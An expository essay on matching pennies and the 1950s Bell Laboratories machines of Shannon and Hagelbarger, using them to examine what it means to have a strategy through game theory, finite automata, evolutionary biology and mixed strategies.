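# Whether a simple game-playing machine can have a strategy

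## The guessing game and the machines built to play it

Matching pennies, or odds and evens, is a guessing game for two players. Each player secretly chooses heads or tails, then both reveal their choices. One player, the matcher, wins if the choices agree, and the other wins if they differ. In the early 1950s two researchers at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American Bell telephone system, each built a machine that played this game against people. The machines ran on relays, which are switches that an electric current opens and closes. Colleagues who played against one tried to be unpredictable, but over some dozens of rounds they usually lost more than they won.

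Someone who has lost like this might say that the machine had a strategy. A sceptic would reply that some relays opened and closed as they were wired to, and that the loser has read a plan into them. Does the machine have a strategy, or does it only appear to? If it does have one, does a machine that tosses a coin in every round also have one, or a machine whose lever has jammed on heads?

The machines suit the question because their builders wrote down how they work, the mechanism can be described on a page, and mathematicians have a complete theory of the game. Two people can agree on every fact about how such a machine works and still disagree about whether it has a strategy, if they differ on what having a strategy requires.

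### The rules and the safe way to play

A round consists of one choice by each player, followed by a win for one of them. If each win earns a point and each loss costs one, the payoffs are as follows, with the matcher's first:

| | Other player: heads | Other player: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Matcher: heads | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| Matcher: tails | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

The matcher's best choice is whatever the other player is about to choose, so neither heads nor tails is better in itself. But the matcher can play without any information about the other player by tossing a fair coin in every round and playing whatever comes up.

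To see what this achieves, let p be the probability that the matcher plays heads and q the probability that the other player does. The matcher wins if both play heads, which happens with probability pq, or if both play tails, which happens with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). The matcher's chance of winning the round is therefore

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

If p is one half, the expression becomes q/2 + (1 − q)/2, which is one half whatever q is. An opponent who always plays heads therefore wins half the rounds against the coin on average, as does one who alternates or one who has studied every earlier toss. Changing q from round to round doesn't help, because the calculation holds separately in each round. It assumes only that the opponent knows nothing about how the present toss will fall.

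The same arithmetic limits the coin-tosser, who wins only half the rounds even against an opponent with glaring habits. The matcher's average gain per round, from the payoffs above, is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), which is zero whenever either player uses equal odds. To do better than break even, the matcher has to favour the same side as the other player. If the other player chooses heads six times in ten, a matcher who always plays heads wins 60 per cent of the rounds, but only until the other player notices and switches to tails, after which the matcher wins none.

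In game theory, two players' ways of playing form a Nash equilibrium if neither player could gain by changing only their own. *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2019) states the standard result for repeated matching pennies, which is that the only equilibrium has both players making a new random choice with equal odds in every round. Against people who played that way, no machine could win more than half the rounds on average. The Bell Laboratories machines had a chance because people find it hard to be random. Their choices fall into patterns that depend on what has just happened in the game.

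### Shannon's machine

Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, described his machine in a March 1953 memorandum titled "A Mind-Reading (?) Machine". According to the memo's opening, quoted in LiteratePrograms' *Mind reading machine (AWK)*, it was a somewhat simplified model of a machine designed by his colleague D. W. Hagelbarger. Shannon also mentioned that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, had worked out the game's equal-odds solution, and that Edgar Allan Poe, in "The Purloined Letter", had written of a schoolboy who wins by working out what his opponent is thinking. Shannon wrote that his own machine was "aimed more nearly at Poe's method of play than von Neumann's". It tries to win more than half the rounds, despite the risks of doing so.

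Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023) reprints the part of the memo that explains the mechanism. The machine plays as matcher and classifies each point in the game by three facts about its opponent's last two rounds: whether the opponent won the earlier round, whether they then played the same choice or a different one, and whether they won the later round. Each fact has two possible values, so there are eight situations, such as "lost, played differently, won." For each situation, the machine records whether the opponent next repeats their last choice or changes it.

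To choose its own move, the machine checks whether the opponent has shown a repeated pattern of behaviour in the present situation. If it has such a pattern on record, it assumes that the pattern will hold again. Otherwise, it chooses at random. Breazu, Volovici and colleagues rebuilt both Bell Laboratories machines in software. Their paper, *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (2020), takes "repeated" to mean that the opponent did the same thing the last two times the situation arose. This is a natural reading of the memo, in which the machine plays at random unless the player repeats a pattern "at least twice".

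One round then goes like this:

1. The outcomes of the last two rounds select one of the eight situations.
2. The machine's circuits consult the record for that situation, which holds what the opponent did on the last two visits to it.
3. If both entries are "same", the predicted choice is the opponent's previous choice. If both are "different", it is the opposite of that choice. The machine plays the predicted choice, since it wins by matching.
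4. If the two entries disagree, or if there are fewer than two, a random device decides. In Shannon's and Hagelbarger's machines, as LiteratePrograms notes, rapidly rotating mechanical parts supplied the randomness.
5. Once both players have chosen, the opponent's actual behaviour goes into the record for that situation and the older of two existing entries drops out.

To say that the machine predicts is thus to say no more than that the record, and not the rotating parts, set its next move. The memory is tiny. Two entries for each of eight situations come to sixteen binary digits, which agrees with the figure of 16 bits in a South China Morning Post review of a book on the subject by William Poundstone. (The circuits must also hold the results of the last two rounds, to know which situation they are in.)

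The machine doesn't record heads or tails as such, so it can't store the fact that someone likes heads. It can still beat a person who always plays heads, because that person repeats their previous choice in every situation. Only four of the eight situations can arise against such a player, and each must occur twice before the machine starts predicting. The first two rounds come before any situation exists. So the machine plays at most ten rounds at random and wins all the others. The same bound holds against a person who strictly alternates between heads and tails.

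Some programs named after Shannon's machine do not follow the memo. The LiteratePrograms version, described there as a 1970s form of the algorithm, keeps a running tally for each situation. When it has only one observation, it acts on it with odds of three to one, whereas Shannon's machine chose at random with even odds.

### Twelve rounds, step by step

Breazu and colleagues print a game of 27 rounds in which their version of Shannon's machine plays a second copy of itself. The first twelve rounds show how the rule works. The situation always describes the opponent's last two rounds, and the third column shows what the machine has recorded for that situation before it moves.

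| Round | Situation | On record | Machine plays | Opponent plays | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none yet | – | tails, at random | heads | opponent |
| 2 | none yet | – | tails, at random | heads | opponent |
| 3 | won, same, won | nothing | tails, at random | heads (same) | opponent |
| 4 | won, same, won | same | tails, at random | heads (same) | opponent |
| 5 | won, same, won | same, same | heads, predicted | heads (same) | machine |
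| 6 | won, same, lost | nothing | tails, at random | heads (same) | opponent |
| 7 | lost, same, won | nothing | heads, at random | tails (different) | opponent |
| 8 | won, different, won | nothing | heads, at random | tails (same) | opponent |
| 9 | won, same, won | same, same | tails, predicted | heads (different) | opponent |
| 10 | won, different, won | same | tails, at random | tails (different) | machine |
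| 11 | won, different, lost | nothing | tails, at random | tails (same) | machine |
| 12 | lost, same, lost | nothing | heads, at random | tails (same) | opponent |

Before rounds 3 and 4, the opponent has just won twice with the same choice, and both times the opponent repeats it. That makes a pattern, so when the situation comes up again before round 5, the machine predicts heads again, plays heads, and wins its first round. Before round 9 the same situation comes up, and the record is unchanged. The opponent's last choice is now tails, so the machine plays tails, but the opponent switches and the prediction fails.

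The failure changes the record to "same, different", so in round 16, the next time the opponent has won twice with the same choice, the machine moves at random. The opponent switches again, which changes the record to "different, different". In round 21 the machine therefore predicts a switch, the opposite of its original prediction, and wins.

The machine rarely predicts so early in a game. After round 12, none of the eight records holds two entries that agree, so its next move would be random in any situation. Over the whole game of 27 rounds, it predicts six times (in rounds 5, 9, 20, 21, 22 and 27), is right three times, and wins 11 rounds. Anyone who played a dozen rounds against Shannon's machine would mostly have faced random moves, which is why its advantage over people takes dozens of rounds to appear.

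An opponent can also use the rule against the machine by keeping the same eight records with pencil and paper. They then know in which rounds the machine will predict and what it will play, and can do the opposite. If the record for a situation is "same, same", the opponent plays differently and is certain to win. The record becomes "same, different", so the next time that situation arises the machine moves at random and the opponent has an even chance of winning. If they play differently again, the record becomes "different, different", and on the visit after that they can play the same and be certain to win. Sure wins alternate with even chances, so the opponent wins three rounds in four in the long run. Hardly anyone could keep this up in their head. According to Mother Jones' *How Understanding Randomness Will Give You Mind-Reading Powers* (2014), Poundstone knows of only one person among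 all those tested who could beat the machine, Shannon himself. According to the South China Morning Post review, the machine beat "all comers". The two accounts are consistent if that phrase excludes Shannon as the inventor, but neither is as strong evidence as a tally of rounds would be.

### Hagelbarger's machine

The machine that Shannon simplified was called SEER. Hagelbarger (1956), in *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot*, described this machine for matching pennies as a step toward computers that adjust themselves to a changing environment. Computers had already done well at routine work, and he thought self-adjusting ones might also be useful, especially to a telephone industry with many customers whose needs kept changing.

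SEER also distinguishes eight situations, which Hagelbarger called states of play, but it defines them by its own plays and results: whether it won the round before last, whether it played the same or differently in the last round, and whether it won the last round. For each state it has a memory cell with two parts, which Breazu and colleagues describe in Hagelbarger's words.

The first part is a counter that starts at zero and runs from −3 to +3. After each round in the state, the counter goes up by one if SEER should have repeated its previous choice to win, and down by one if it should have changed. A positive number favours repeating the previous choice and a negative one favours changing it. Because the counter stops at either end, a hundred rounds of one pattern move it no further from zero than three rounds do. Hagelbarger wrote that the stops "in effect make the machine forget ancient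 history".

The second part holds SEER's results in the last two rounds that it played in that state, and these decide how closely it follows the counter:

- If SEER won both, it does what the counter indicates.
- If it won one of them, it follows the counter with odds of three to one.
- If it lost both, it ignores the counter and plays the same or differently with equal odds.

Shannon's machine has nothing like this second part. It doesn't track how well its predictions do, although a failed prediction does stop it from predicting for a while, because the two entries it relied on no longer match. SEER's play depends directly on its success. After losing twice in a state, it returns to equal odds there, which is the only way of playing that no opponent can exploit.

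This protection has a drawback, which shows in another game that Breazu and colleagues print, between two copies of SEER. From round 18 to round 23 one copy plays tails every time while its opponent plays heads, and it loses all six rounds. From round 20 on it is always in the same state: it lost, played the same, and lost again. The rules imply that the counter for that state stands at +1 before round 20 and that the losses in rounds 20 and 21 bring it down to −1. The counter now indicates a change to heads, which would have been right. But because SEER has just lost twice in this state, the random device decides its moves in rounds 22 to 24 instead. It produces "same" in rounds 22 and 23, both of which SEER loses, and "different" only in round 24.

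Shannon's machine and SEER sort the rounds of a game into the same eight groups under different labels. Shannon's machine models the opponent, whereas SEER's states describe SEER, and Breazu and colleagues regard this change in point of view as the main difference between the two. But each of SEER's states corresponds to exactly one of Shannon's situations. If SEER won, played the same and won again, then its opponent lost, played the same and lost again. If SEER won, played the same and lost, its opponent must have changed, so in Shannon's terms the opponent lost, played differently and won. The predictions correspond too, since anyone who knows who won the last round can translate "SEER should play the same" into a statement about what the opponent will do. The machines do differ in how much they store for each group and in what makes them choose at random.

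The best-known result is SEER's record against people. Tian and colleagues, citing Hagelbarger's paper, give it as 5,218 wins in 9,795 rounds, which is 53.3 per cent, or about 320 more wins than an even split. The section on random play discusses how likely luck alone is to produce such a surplus. The percentage understates how well SEER predicted, because it includes the rounds in which SEER moved at random and could expect to win only half. If, for illustration, half of its moves had been random, it would have had to win more than 56 per cent of the other rounds to reach that total.

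### The simpler machine against the more complicated one

Hagelbarger also reported that a third machine, built as an umpire, connected the two and let them play several thousand games against each other. Shannon's machine, which had about half as many relays as its opponent, won by "about 55-45", and Hagelbarger credited its "agility".

Breazu and colleagues set out to test the claim. They wrote both machines as computer programs, with the computer's random number generator in place of the rotating parts. Since each machine plays as matcher, and two matchers cannot play each other, their program showed one of the machines the reverse of the other's choice. They ran ten games of 200 rounds and noted the score along the way:

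| Rounds played | SEER, average wins | Shannon's machine, average wins | Games in which Shannon's machine led |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23.1 | 26.9 | 7 of 10 |
| 100 | 44.2 | 55.8 | 10 of 10 |
| 200 | 87.2 | 112.8 | 10 of 10 |

The final scores ranged from 95–105 to 77–123. Shannon's machine won 56.4 per cent of all 2,000 rounds. Breazu and colleagues attribute the closer scores of the first 50 rounds to empty memories, since both machines mostly guess until their records fill.

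All ten games went the same way, though ten is a small number, and the result agrees in direction with the one from the 1950s. Whether the two results also agree in size is harder to judge. Breazu and colleagues find it remarkable that their average after 100 rounds was 55.8 to 44.2, and they take the old figure of "55-45" as a hint that the original games lasted 100 rounds. They concede that the meaning of the old figure is not obvious. It could just as well be a percentage over the whole contest.

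Hagelbarger's word "agility" suggests an untested explanation for the simpler machine's win that fits the mechanisms. If an opponent reverses after behaving in one way for a long time, SEER's counter starts at one of its stops, three steps from zero, and needs four contrary rounds in the same state of play before it favours the new behaviour. Shannon's machine stops predicting after one contrary round and predicts the new behaviour after two. A short memory is therefore an advantage against an opponent whose play keeps shifting, as a learning machine's does. It would be less of an advantage against someone whose habits were steady but noisy, since a single slip sends Shannon's machine back to guessing at random but hardly moves a counter at its stop. So the contest does not show which machine did better against people.

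Shannon's machine is not the best possible player of its kind either. Breazu and colleagues wrote a third program that searches the whole record of the game for earlier stretches resembling the most recent rounds, and bases its prediction on the longest one that points clearly to one choice. In games of 200 rounds, it beat SEER by 112.6 to 87.4 on average and Shannon's machine by 113.7 to 86.3. It also usually won against people, but Breazu and colleagues did not report those scores because the results varied too much between people to be statistically useful. Tian and colleagues report a firmer result against people for a later program of a different design, which beat 27 of 30 volunteers.

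### Six machines for testing the idea of a strategy

The builders used the word "strategy" freely. Hagelbarger wrote that Shannon's machine "follows a simplified version of the same strategy" as his own. *Computers and Automata*, a survey article Shannon wrote in the same year as the memo, describes learning machines as starting with the rules of a game and perhaps an elementary strategy, which they then improve through experience. These passages do not show whether the two men meant the word literally, as they would of a chess player, or as shorthand for the design of a circuit.

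In the same article, Shannon sorted game-playing machines into four types and ranked lowest those that work from a "dictionary". The designer settles the proper move for every possible position in advance, and the machine looks it up. Shannon thought the method "rather uninteresting", and feasible only for very simple games because of the memory it needs. Even for matching pennies the memory grows fast. A round can end in four ways, so a dictionary with a separate answer for every possible course of a twelve-round game would need 5,592,405 entries. Such a dictionary is still logically possible, and its moves could be exactly those of Shannon's machine with its sixteen bits. This makes the question harder, because we must also ask whether one of the two machines has a strategy if the other does.

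Shannon's machine and such a dictionary are the last two of six test machines. The other four are simpler. All six play as matcher.

- **The stuck lever** always plays heads.
- **The coin** chooses at random, with equal odds, afresh in every round.
- **The tape** plays back a list of choices that somebody drew at random before the game.
- **The copier** plays whatever its opponent played in the previous round, and heads in the first.
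- **The predictor** is Shannon's machine, which records how its opponent behaves in the eight situations, follows any repeated pattern and otherwise plays at random.
- **The table** is a list of ready answers, one for each possible history (the full record of both players' choices so far), that gives the same moves as the predictor.

The last definition needs an addition because the predictor sometimes moves at random, which a written list cannot do. Wherever the predictor would choose at random, whoever wrote the table made one toss beforehand and recorded the result. The comparison assumes that the predictor's random choices happen to match the recorded ones, so someone who watched only the moves could not tell the machines apart.

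The later sections test these six machines against the proposed requirements for having a strategy, one requirement at a time.

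## Strategy as a rule for every situation

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave "strategy" the meaning it still has in game theory, a complete plan that fixes in advance the player's move in every situation that could arise. A vague instruction such as "play boldly" does not count, nor does a single clever move, because neither specifies what to do in every situation. *God numbers for Graphs, Games and Groups* (2026) reproduces a page by von Neumann that describes a player who "enters the play with a theory worked out in detail".

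That phrase suggests a person who has thought about the game and knows what he is going to do, but the formal definition keeps only the detailed plan. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, a player's pure strategy "specifies her choice for each time she has to choose". ("Pure" means that the plan leaves nothing to chance. A mixed strategy, covered in the next section, is a random choice among such plans.) The definition doesn't require the player to have drawn up the plan, or even to know what it is.

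### Counting the plans for three rounds

*Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) counts a player's plans by multiplying the numbers of options at every point where the player might have to choose. A player with three such points, offering three, two and four options, has 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 plans. The textbook gives this rule for games in which players move in turn and see every earlier move. In matching pennies, the players choose at the same time, but each knows the record of all earlier rounds, so each possible history is a point at which a player chooses. Each history offers two options and therefore doubles the number of plans.

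Take a game of three rounds, and suppose that a plan responds only to the opponent's past choices. Before round 1 there is one history, the empty one. There are two before round 2 and four before round 3, which makes seven histories and 2⁷ = 128 plans. Three of them look like this:

| Opponent's choices so far | Stuck lever | Tape reading heads, tails, tails | Copier |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | heads | heads | heads |
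| heads | heads | tails | heads |
| tails | heads | tails | tails |
| heads, heads | heads | tails | heads |
| heads, tails | heads | tails | tails |
| tails, heads | heads | tails | heads |
| tails, tails | heads | tails | tails |

A tape of three choices can be filled in eight ways, so eight of the 128 plans don't depend on the opponent's moves. The stuck lever's plan is one of these eight, and is the same as the plan of a tape with heads written on it three times. In each of the other 120 plans, at least one choice depends on what the opponent has played.

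The number of plans grows quickly if a plan may also respond to the player's own past choices. Each round can then end in four ways, so there are 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 histories and 2²¹ = 2,097,152 plans. Most of the increase makes no difference to play. The stuck lever, for example, can never face a history in which it has played tails, and any player who keeps to a plan can reach only seven of the 21 histories. The plan's entries for the other 14 can be filled in 2¹⁴ = 16,384 ways without changing a move, and 128 × 16,384 = 2,097,152.

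A complete plan includes entries for situations that cannot arise if the player follows it. One reason to include them is that players make mistakes. Someone who meant to show heads but showed tails still has to play the next round. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* offers another justification, which is to read a strategy as the opponent's belief about what the player would do, rather than as the player's own plan. That may suit a theory in which players have correct expectations about each other, but it fits the Bell Laboratories games badly. Shannon's colleagues lost because they had no accurate belief about what the machine would do next. If the machine's strategy had to be their belief about it, the machine would have had no real strategy in the very games in which it did well.

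The way each machine is built determines even the useless entries, which cover situations that never arise in an ordinary game. If someone reversed the choice that the copier displayed, the copier would still copy its opponent in the next round. The predictor might play differently afterwards, because the reversal would change who won the round and therefore which of the eight situations came next.

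### The copier as an automaton

A machine can follow a plan without storing a list of what to do in every situation. *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein, 1986) represents players of repeated games as Moore machines, a standard device from computer science. A Moore machine has a finite set of internal states, including a starting state. One rule gives the move it makes in each state, and another gives the next state, based on the current state and the opponent's latest move.

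The copier needs two states:

| State | Copier plays | Next state if the opponent plays heads | Next state if the opponent plays tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| H (start) | heads | H | T |
| T | tails | H | T |

Suppose the opponent plays tails, tails, heads. The copier starts in H and plays heads. The opponent's first tails moves it to T, so it plays tails. The second tails keeps it there, so it plays tails again. The opponent's heads then returns it to H. Two states and four arrows cover the whole column of seven entries in the earlier table, as well as every longer game. The stuck lever needs only one state, with both arrows leading back to it.

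Both machines have counterparts among Rubinstein's examples. His first has one state and always makes the same move. His second has two states and plays "tit for tat", which means it starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. All of his machines change state only in response to the opponent's move. The machine's own move doesn't need to be a separate input, because the state already determines it, so a Moore machine implements one of the 128 plans of the smaller kind.

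Any of those 128 plans can run on a machine with seven or fewer states, because the machine needs at most one state for each history. If the game never ends, some plans can't run on any finite machine. One example is to play tails in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and heads in all the others. Against an opponent who always makes the same move, a machine with n states must return to an earlier state by round n + 1. From then on it repeats the same cycle of moves, so it can't keep increasing the gaps between tails as the plan requires. The plan still meets the definition of a strategy, which requires a complete plan but not a finite machine that can carry it out.

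The predictor is close to being a Moore machine. Once its records are full, its state can be written as 20 binary digits, with 16 for the records, three for the present situation and one for the opponent's last choice, so it has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible states. The definition has to be loosened slightly to include it, because in many of these states the rotating parts pick the move, and the next state depends on their pick.

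### Putting a price on states

Economists had their own reason for replacing plans with machines. The usual theory lets players adopt any plan, however intricate, without penalty. Rubinstein wanted to account for the resources it takes to operate a rule of behaviour, so he deducted a small amount from each player's payoff in every round for each state of their machine, used or unused. His players choose the machine with the highest average payoff, and if two machines earn the same average, they prefer the one with fewer states.

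He tried this on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player either cooperates or defects. In his version, both players get 2 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player loses 1. Two players who use tit for tat cooperate forever, so neither machine enters its second state, which punishes defection. Each player can therefore drop that state, save the fee and still earn 2 per round. But the resulting one-state machine always cooperates, so an opponent does better by defecting against it.

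Rubinstein proved that steady cooperation cannot be a stable outcome if players may change machines at any stage of the game. Either both players defect throughout, or they take turns exploiting each other, which gives each an average payoff of 1 if the turns are equal. He also described a pair of machines that punish each other at first and then settle into their regular pattern. That pair is stable as long as the players must keep the machines they began with, because the punishing states then serve a purpose.

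These results come from the fee, not from the limit to finite machines. Rubinstein noted that players limited to finite machines still have a wide range of equilibria, including cooperation, when there is no fee for states. In *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, Rubinstein and Abreu (1988) extended the analysis to players who weigh payoffs against complexity in other ways, and again found that counting complexity against a player sharply narrows the range of equilibria. In symmetric games where each player has two choices and complexity only breaks ties, every equilibrium payoff lies on one of the two diagonals of the payoff table.

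A hard limit on size can have the opposite effect from a fee. According to *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, limiting the number of states can justify cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma of fixed length, even though the players still strictly maximise their payoffs. Ben-Porath (1993), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, also measured a strategy by the size of the smallest automaton that can carry it out, and applied this measure to games like matching pennies, in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

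Automata let game theorists compare the simplicity of strategies and work out what follows if players value simplicity. Against an opponent who always plays heads, the stuck lever and the copier both win every round, so a player who prefers simpler strategies should choose the lever, which has fewer states.

Rubinstein acknowledged that counting states is a naive measure of complexity, since it ignores how complicated the rule for changing state may be, and that describing a player's behaviour as a machine is somewhat artificial. His model also treats the player and the machine as separate. The player chooses an automaton, pays for it and collects the winnings, and the automaton carries out the chosen strategy.

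### Does everything that moves have a strategy?

Defined this way, a strategy seems very easy to have. The argument from triviality runs as follows:

1. A strategy is any rule that assigns a move to every possible history.
2. A device that would produce a move after every history realises such a rule.
3. A device that realises such a rule has a strategy.
4. The stuck lever would produce heads after every history.
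5. Therefore the stuck lever has a strategy.

By the same reasoning, a penny glued to the table heads up would have a strategy. Anyone who finds this absurd must reject one of the first four statements.

The claim about the lever is a fact about it, and the definition of a strategy comes from game theory. The claim about realising a rule also holds, but it concerns what a machine would do, including in situations that never arise. A game of three rounds passes through only three of the seven histories, so any record of play agrees with 2⁴ = 16 of the 128 plans. If the opponent has begun with heads twice, the lever and the copier have each played heads three times. They still realise different rules, because the copier would have switched after tails, and we can establish that only by examining the mechanism. A lever that really is stuck does realise the rule "always heads". A later section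 covers whether behaviour that fits a rule differs from behaviour that the rule guides.

One reply accepts the remaining step, from realising a rule to having a strategy, and denies that the conclusion is absurd. On this view, people who object to the lever confuse having a strategy with having a clever one. Game theorists have as good a reason to count "always heads" as a strategy as mathematicians have to count zero as a number. A claim that two players are in equilibrium covers every plan they could switch to, so the list of plans must be complete. "Always heads" also belongs on the list on its merits, because it is the simplest plan that wins every round against a player who never plays tails.

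The other reply is that having a strategy in this sense doesn't explain anything. People usually say that a player has a strategy in order to explain what the player does, but "The lever plays heads because its strategy is to play heads" doesn't explain why the lever plays heads. And if every device that produces moves has a strategy, then anyone who has seen Shannon's machine play already knows that it has one.

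The bare fact that a device has a strategy in the game-theoretic sense explains nothing, but which strategy it has can explain its score. Suppose the opponent plays tails, heads, tails, heads and so on. The copier is always one step behind and loses every round, while the stuck lever wins half of them. The two rules fully explain this difference, but they don't explain why each device follows the rule it does. The disagreement between the person who lost to Shannon's machine and the sceptic was closer to that second question, since neither doubted that some rule described the relays.

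A person who notices that her opponent favours heads may decide to play heads for the rest of the game and stick to it. She surely has a strategy, though from then on her plan has the same entries as the lever's. Requiring a strategy to respond to the history would count the copier and exclude the lever and the tape, but it would also exclude her plan from that point on. If anything sets her apart from the lever, it is how she came by the plan, or the other plans she could have adopted. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes a related condition in its definition of a game, that each player must have at least two strategies to choose from. The stuck lever has only one, so by that condition it cannot be a player, though it can carry out a strategy for somebody, as an automaton does for one of Rubinstein's players.

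### Strategies without a strategist

Biologists speak of strategies even where nobody has chosen or designed one. John Maynard Smith, who brought game theory into the study of evolution with George Price in the 1970s, used the word for an inherited pattern of behaviour that specifies what an animal will do in any situation it finds itself in. This has the same form as von Neumann's complete plan, though the animal need not know the plan.

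Maynard Smith's standard example has two strategies for contests over food or territory. A hawk fights until it wins or is hurt, and a dove displays but retreats if the other attacks. Suppose the prize adds 2 to an animal's number of offspring and an injury subtracts 4. Two hawks average −1 each, because each has an even chance of the prize or the injury. A hawk that meets a dove gets 2 and the dove gets 0, while two doves average 1 each. A rare hawk in a population of doves therefore gets 2 where the others get 1, so hawks spread. Doves also spread when they are rare, since a dove among hawks gets 0 while the hawks average −1. The two strategies do equally well when half the population are hawks, and the population tends to return to that proportion after any departure from it.

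"Always fight" is as rigid as "always heads", and a machine with a single state could run it. Yet in biology the strategy explains something, because how well it does against the others determines how common it becomes. The biological use of "strategy" therefore avoids the objection that the term explains too little, and it doesn't require foresight or even sensitivity to what the opponent does.

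A hawk inherited its pattern of behavior and can pass it on, it lives among animals with other patterns, and its success affects how many hawks there will be. None of this is true of a jammed lever, which is more like an animal that never fights because it has a broken leg. Such an animal behaves as a dove would, but its offspring will not inherit this behavior, and a biologist would not count it as playing dove.

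A workshop would supply the missing conditions if it built new machines each month in proportion to the wins of the old ones, and copied a jammed lever as faithfully as a working part. Suppose visitors choose heads six times in ten and never learn, so a lever machine wins 60 per cent of its rounds and a coin machine wins 50 per cent. The ratio of lever machines to coin machines then grows by a fifth every month. If the workshop starts with one lever machine and 99 coin machines, lever machines are in the majority after 26 months. In that workshop "always heads" is a strategy in Maynard Smith's sense, and it explains why lever machines came to outnumber coin machines.

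The lever on the shelf may be built exactly like one that rusted solid in a shed. If only the lever on the shelf has a strategy, then having a strategy depends partly on where a device comes from and what happens to its copies, and inspecting the device alone could not establish that it has one. Past success is not necessary. The first hawk in a population of doves counts as playing hawk before selection has had time to favour it, because its offspring will inherit the pattern and the pattern will affect how many offspring it has.

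Shannon's machine does no better than the rusty lever by this standard. A designer gave the machine its rule, and its wins did not lead to more machines like it. If the machine has a strategy and the lever does not, the reason must be different from the one that makes hawks fighters.

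## Random play, and what wins and losses show

In matching pennies, the safest way to play is to choose at random with equal odds. A fixed list of moves is less safe, because an opponent who knew the list would win every round. Still, people often contrast playing at random with playing to a strategy. Someone who denies that a rusty lever has a strategy may well say the same of a coin, reasoning that a player who leaves everything to chance has no plan.

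Game theorists count random play as a kind of strategy. A mixed strategy is a random choice, with fixed odds, among complete deterministic strategies. *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2001) sets out the standard theory, in which the players' random choices are also independent, so neither player's choice reveals anything about the other's.

### The coin and the tape

The word "random" can apply to a record of moves, to the process that produced it, or to somebody's reason for using that process. A record looks random if it has no pattern that would help anyone guess the next entry. A process is random if nothing determines a move before it is chosen. A player may pick a random process because nobody can predict it.

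A record of moves can look random, the process that produces it can be random, and someone can choose that process because it is random. Any of these can occur without the others. A fair coin produces ten heads in a row on average once in 1,024 attempts, and that record doesn't look random. The machines that Breazu and colleagues simulated made moves that looked random but came from a standard function of the C programming language, which computes its numbers by a fixed formula and repeats the same sequence if it starts from the same number. A loose lever that falls either way with equal odds is as random as a coin, but nobody chose it for that reason.

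The tape and the coin differ only in how they produce their moves. Over 20 rounds there are 1,048,576 possible sequences of moves, each equally likely from either machine. No statistical test of the moves could distinguish the machines, however many rounds it covered. Yet an opponent with a copy of the tape wins every round, while an opponent with a full record of the coin's past tosses still wins only half.

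Partial knowledge of the tape is nearly as useful as a copy. Suppose the opponent knows that the tape is one of 1,024 in a catalogue, all drawn at random. Each round eliminates about half of the remaining wrong tapes. After ten rounds about one wrong tape still fits on average, and after 20 rounds the chance that any wrong tape fits is about one in a thousand. From then on the opponent can look up the machine's moves in advance. This method doesn't work against a coin, because the result of a toss isn't recorded anywhere beforehand.

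### Drawing a plan in advance

Making the random choices early is therefore a risk if someone might see them. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that the timing makes no other difference for a player who forgets nothing. A player with a mixed strategy picks one complete plan at random before the game and follows it to the end. In a behaviour strategy, the player makes a new random choice each round, with fixed odds of heads and tails for every possible history of the game. Under Kuhn's theorem, every strategy of either kind has, for such a player, an equivalent of the other kind that gives each possible course of the game the same probability, whatever plan the opponent follows.

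The probability of a whole plan is the product of the probabilities of its entries. There are 128 plans for three rounds that respond only to the opponent's choices, and each has seven entries. If a separate fair toss decides each entry, every plan has probability (1/2)⁷, or 1/128. The tape is drawn from only eight of these plans, each with probability 1/8. But whatever the opponent chooses, any sequence of three moves agrees with 16 of the 128 plans, so the opponent meets it with probability 16/128, or 1/8, the same as with the tape.

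Probabilities over whole plans can also be converted into probabilities for each move. After a given history, the probability of heads is the total probability of the plans that fit the player's moves so far and play heads next, divided by the total probability of all the plans that fit those moves. Suppose a player tosses a coin before the game to decide whether to play like the stuck lever or like the copier. Both plans play heads until the opponent first plays tails, so the player could postpone the toss until then. In the next round, heads and tails are equally likely. If the player chooses heads, only the lever's plan still fits, and the player must play heads for the rest of the game, while choosing tails leaves only the copier's plan.

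If the opponent begins with tails twice, the toss before the game leads either to heads in both of the next two rounds or to tails in both. A player who randomizes separately in each round needs memory to reproduce this. Suppose the player has forgotten the first of these two moves by the time of the second, and plays heads with probability p in the first round and q in the second. Never playing heads and then tails requires p(1 − q) = 0, and never playing tails and then heads requires (1 − p)q = 0. Both equations hold only if p and q are both 0 or both 1, so the player would have to make the same two moves in every game.

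Kuhn's theorem describes a player with memory, which the coin lacks. The coin still matches the tape because its odds never depend on what has happened. The tape needs a little memory to keep track of the round. A device that couldn't tell one round from another could only choose at random, in advance, between "always heads" and "always tails", so it would never produce the varied records that a coin does.

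The copied tape doesn't contradict the theorem, which compares two ways of playing the same game. An opponent with a copy is playing a different game, in which they learn each of the machine's moves before choosing their own.

### What the odds describe

Game theorists interpret the odds in a mixed strategy in several ways, and which machines have one depends on the interpretation. In the simplest, which Osborne and Rubinstein call the naive interpretation, the player deliberately uses a random device. They grant that people sometimes randomise on purpose, as when poker players bluff or tax authorities choose whom to audit. But they doubt that a child playing matching pennies with fingers chooses at random. The child is more likely to be guessing the other player's move or trying to mislead them.

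The theory also has difficulty explaining why a player should bother to toss a coin. If your opponent plays heads and tails with equal odds, you win half the rounds whatever you do, so the coin, the lever and any tape are equally good. According to Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen in *Philosophy of Game Theory*, the game theorist Robert Aumann called this feature of mixed equilibria "intuitively problematic", and the problem is worse if randomising takes time or attention, because a fixed choice would then be better.

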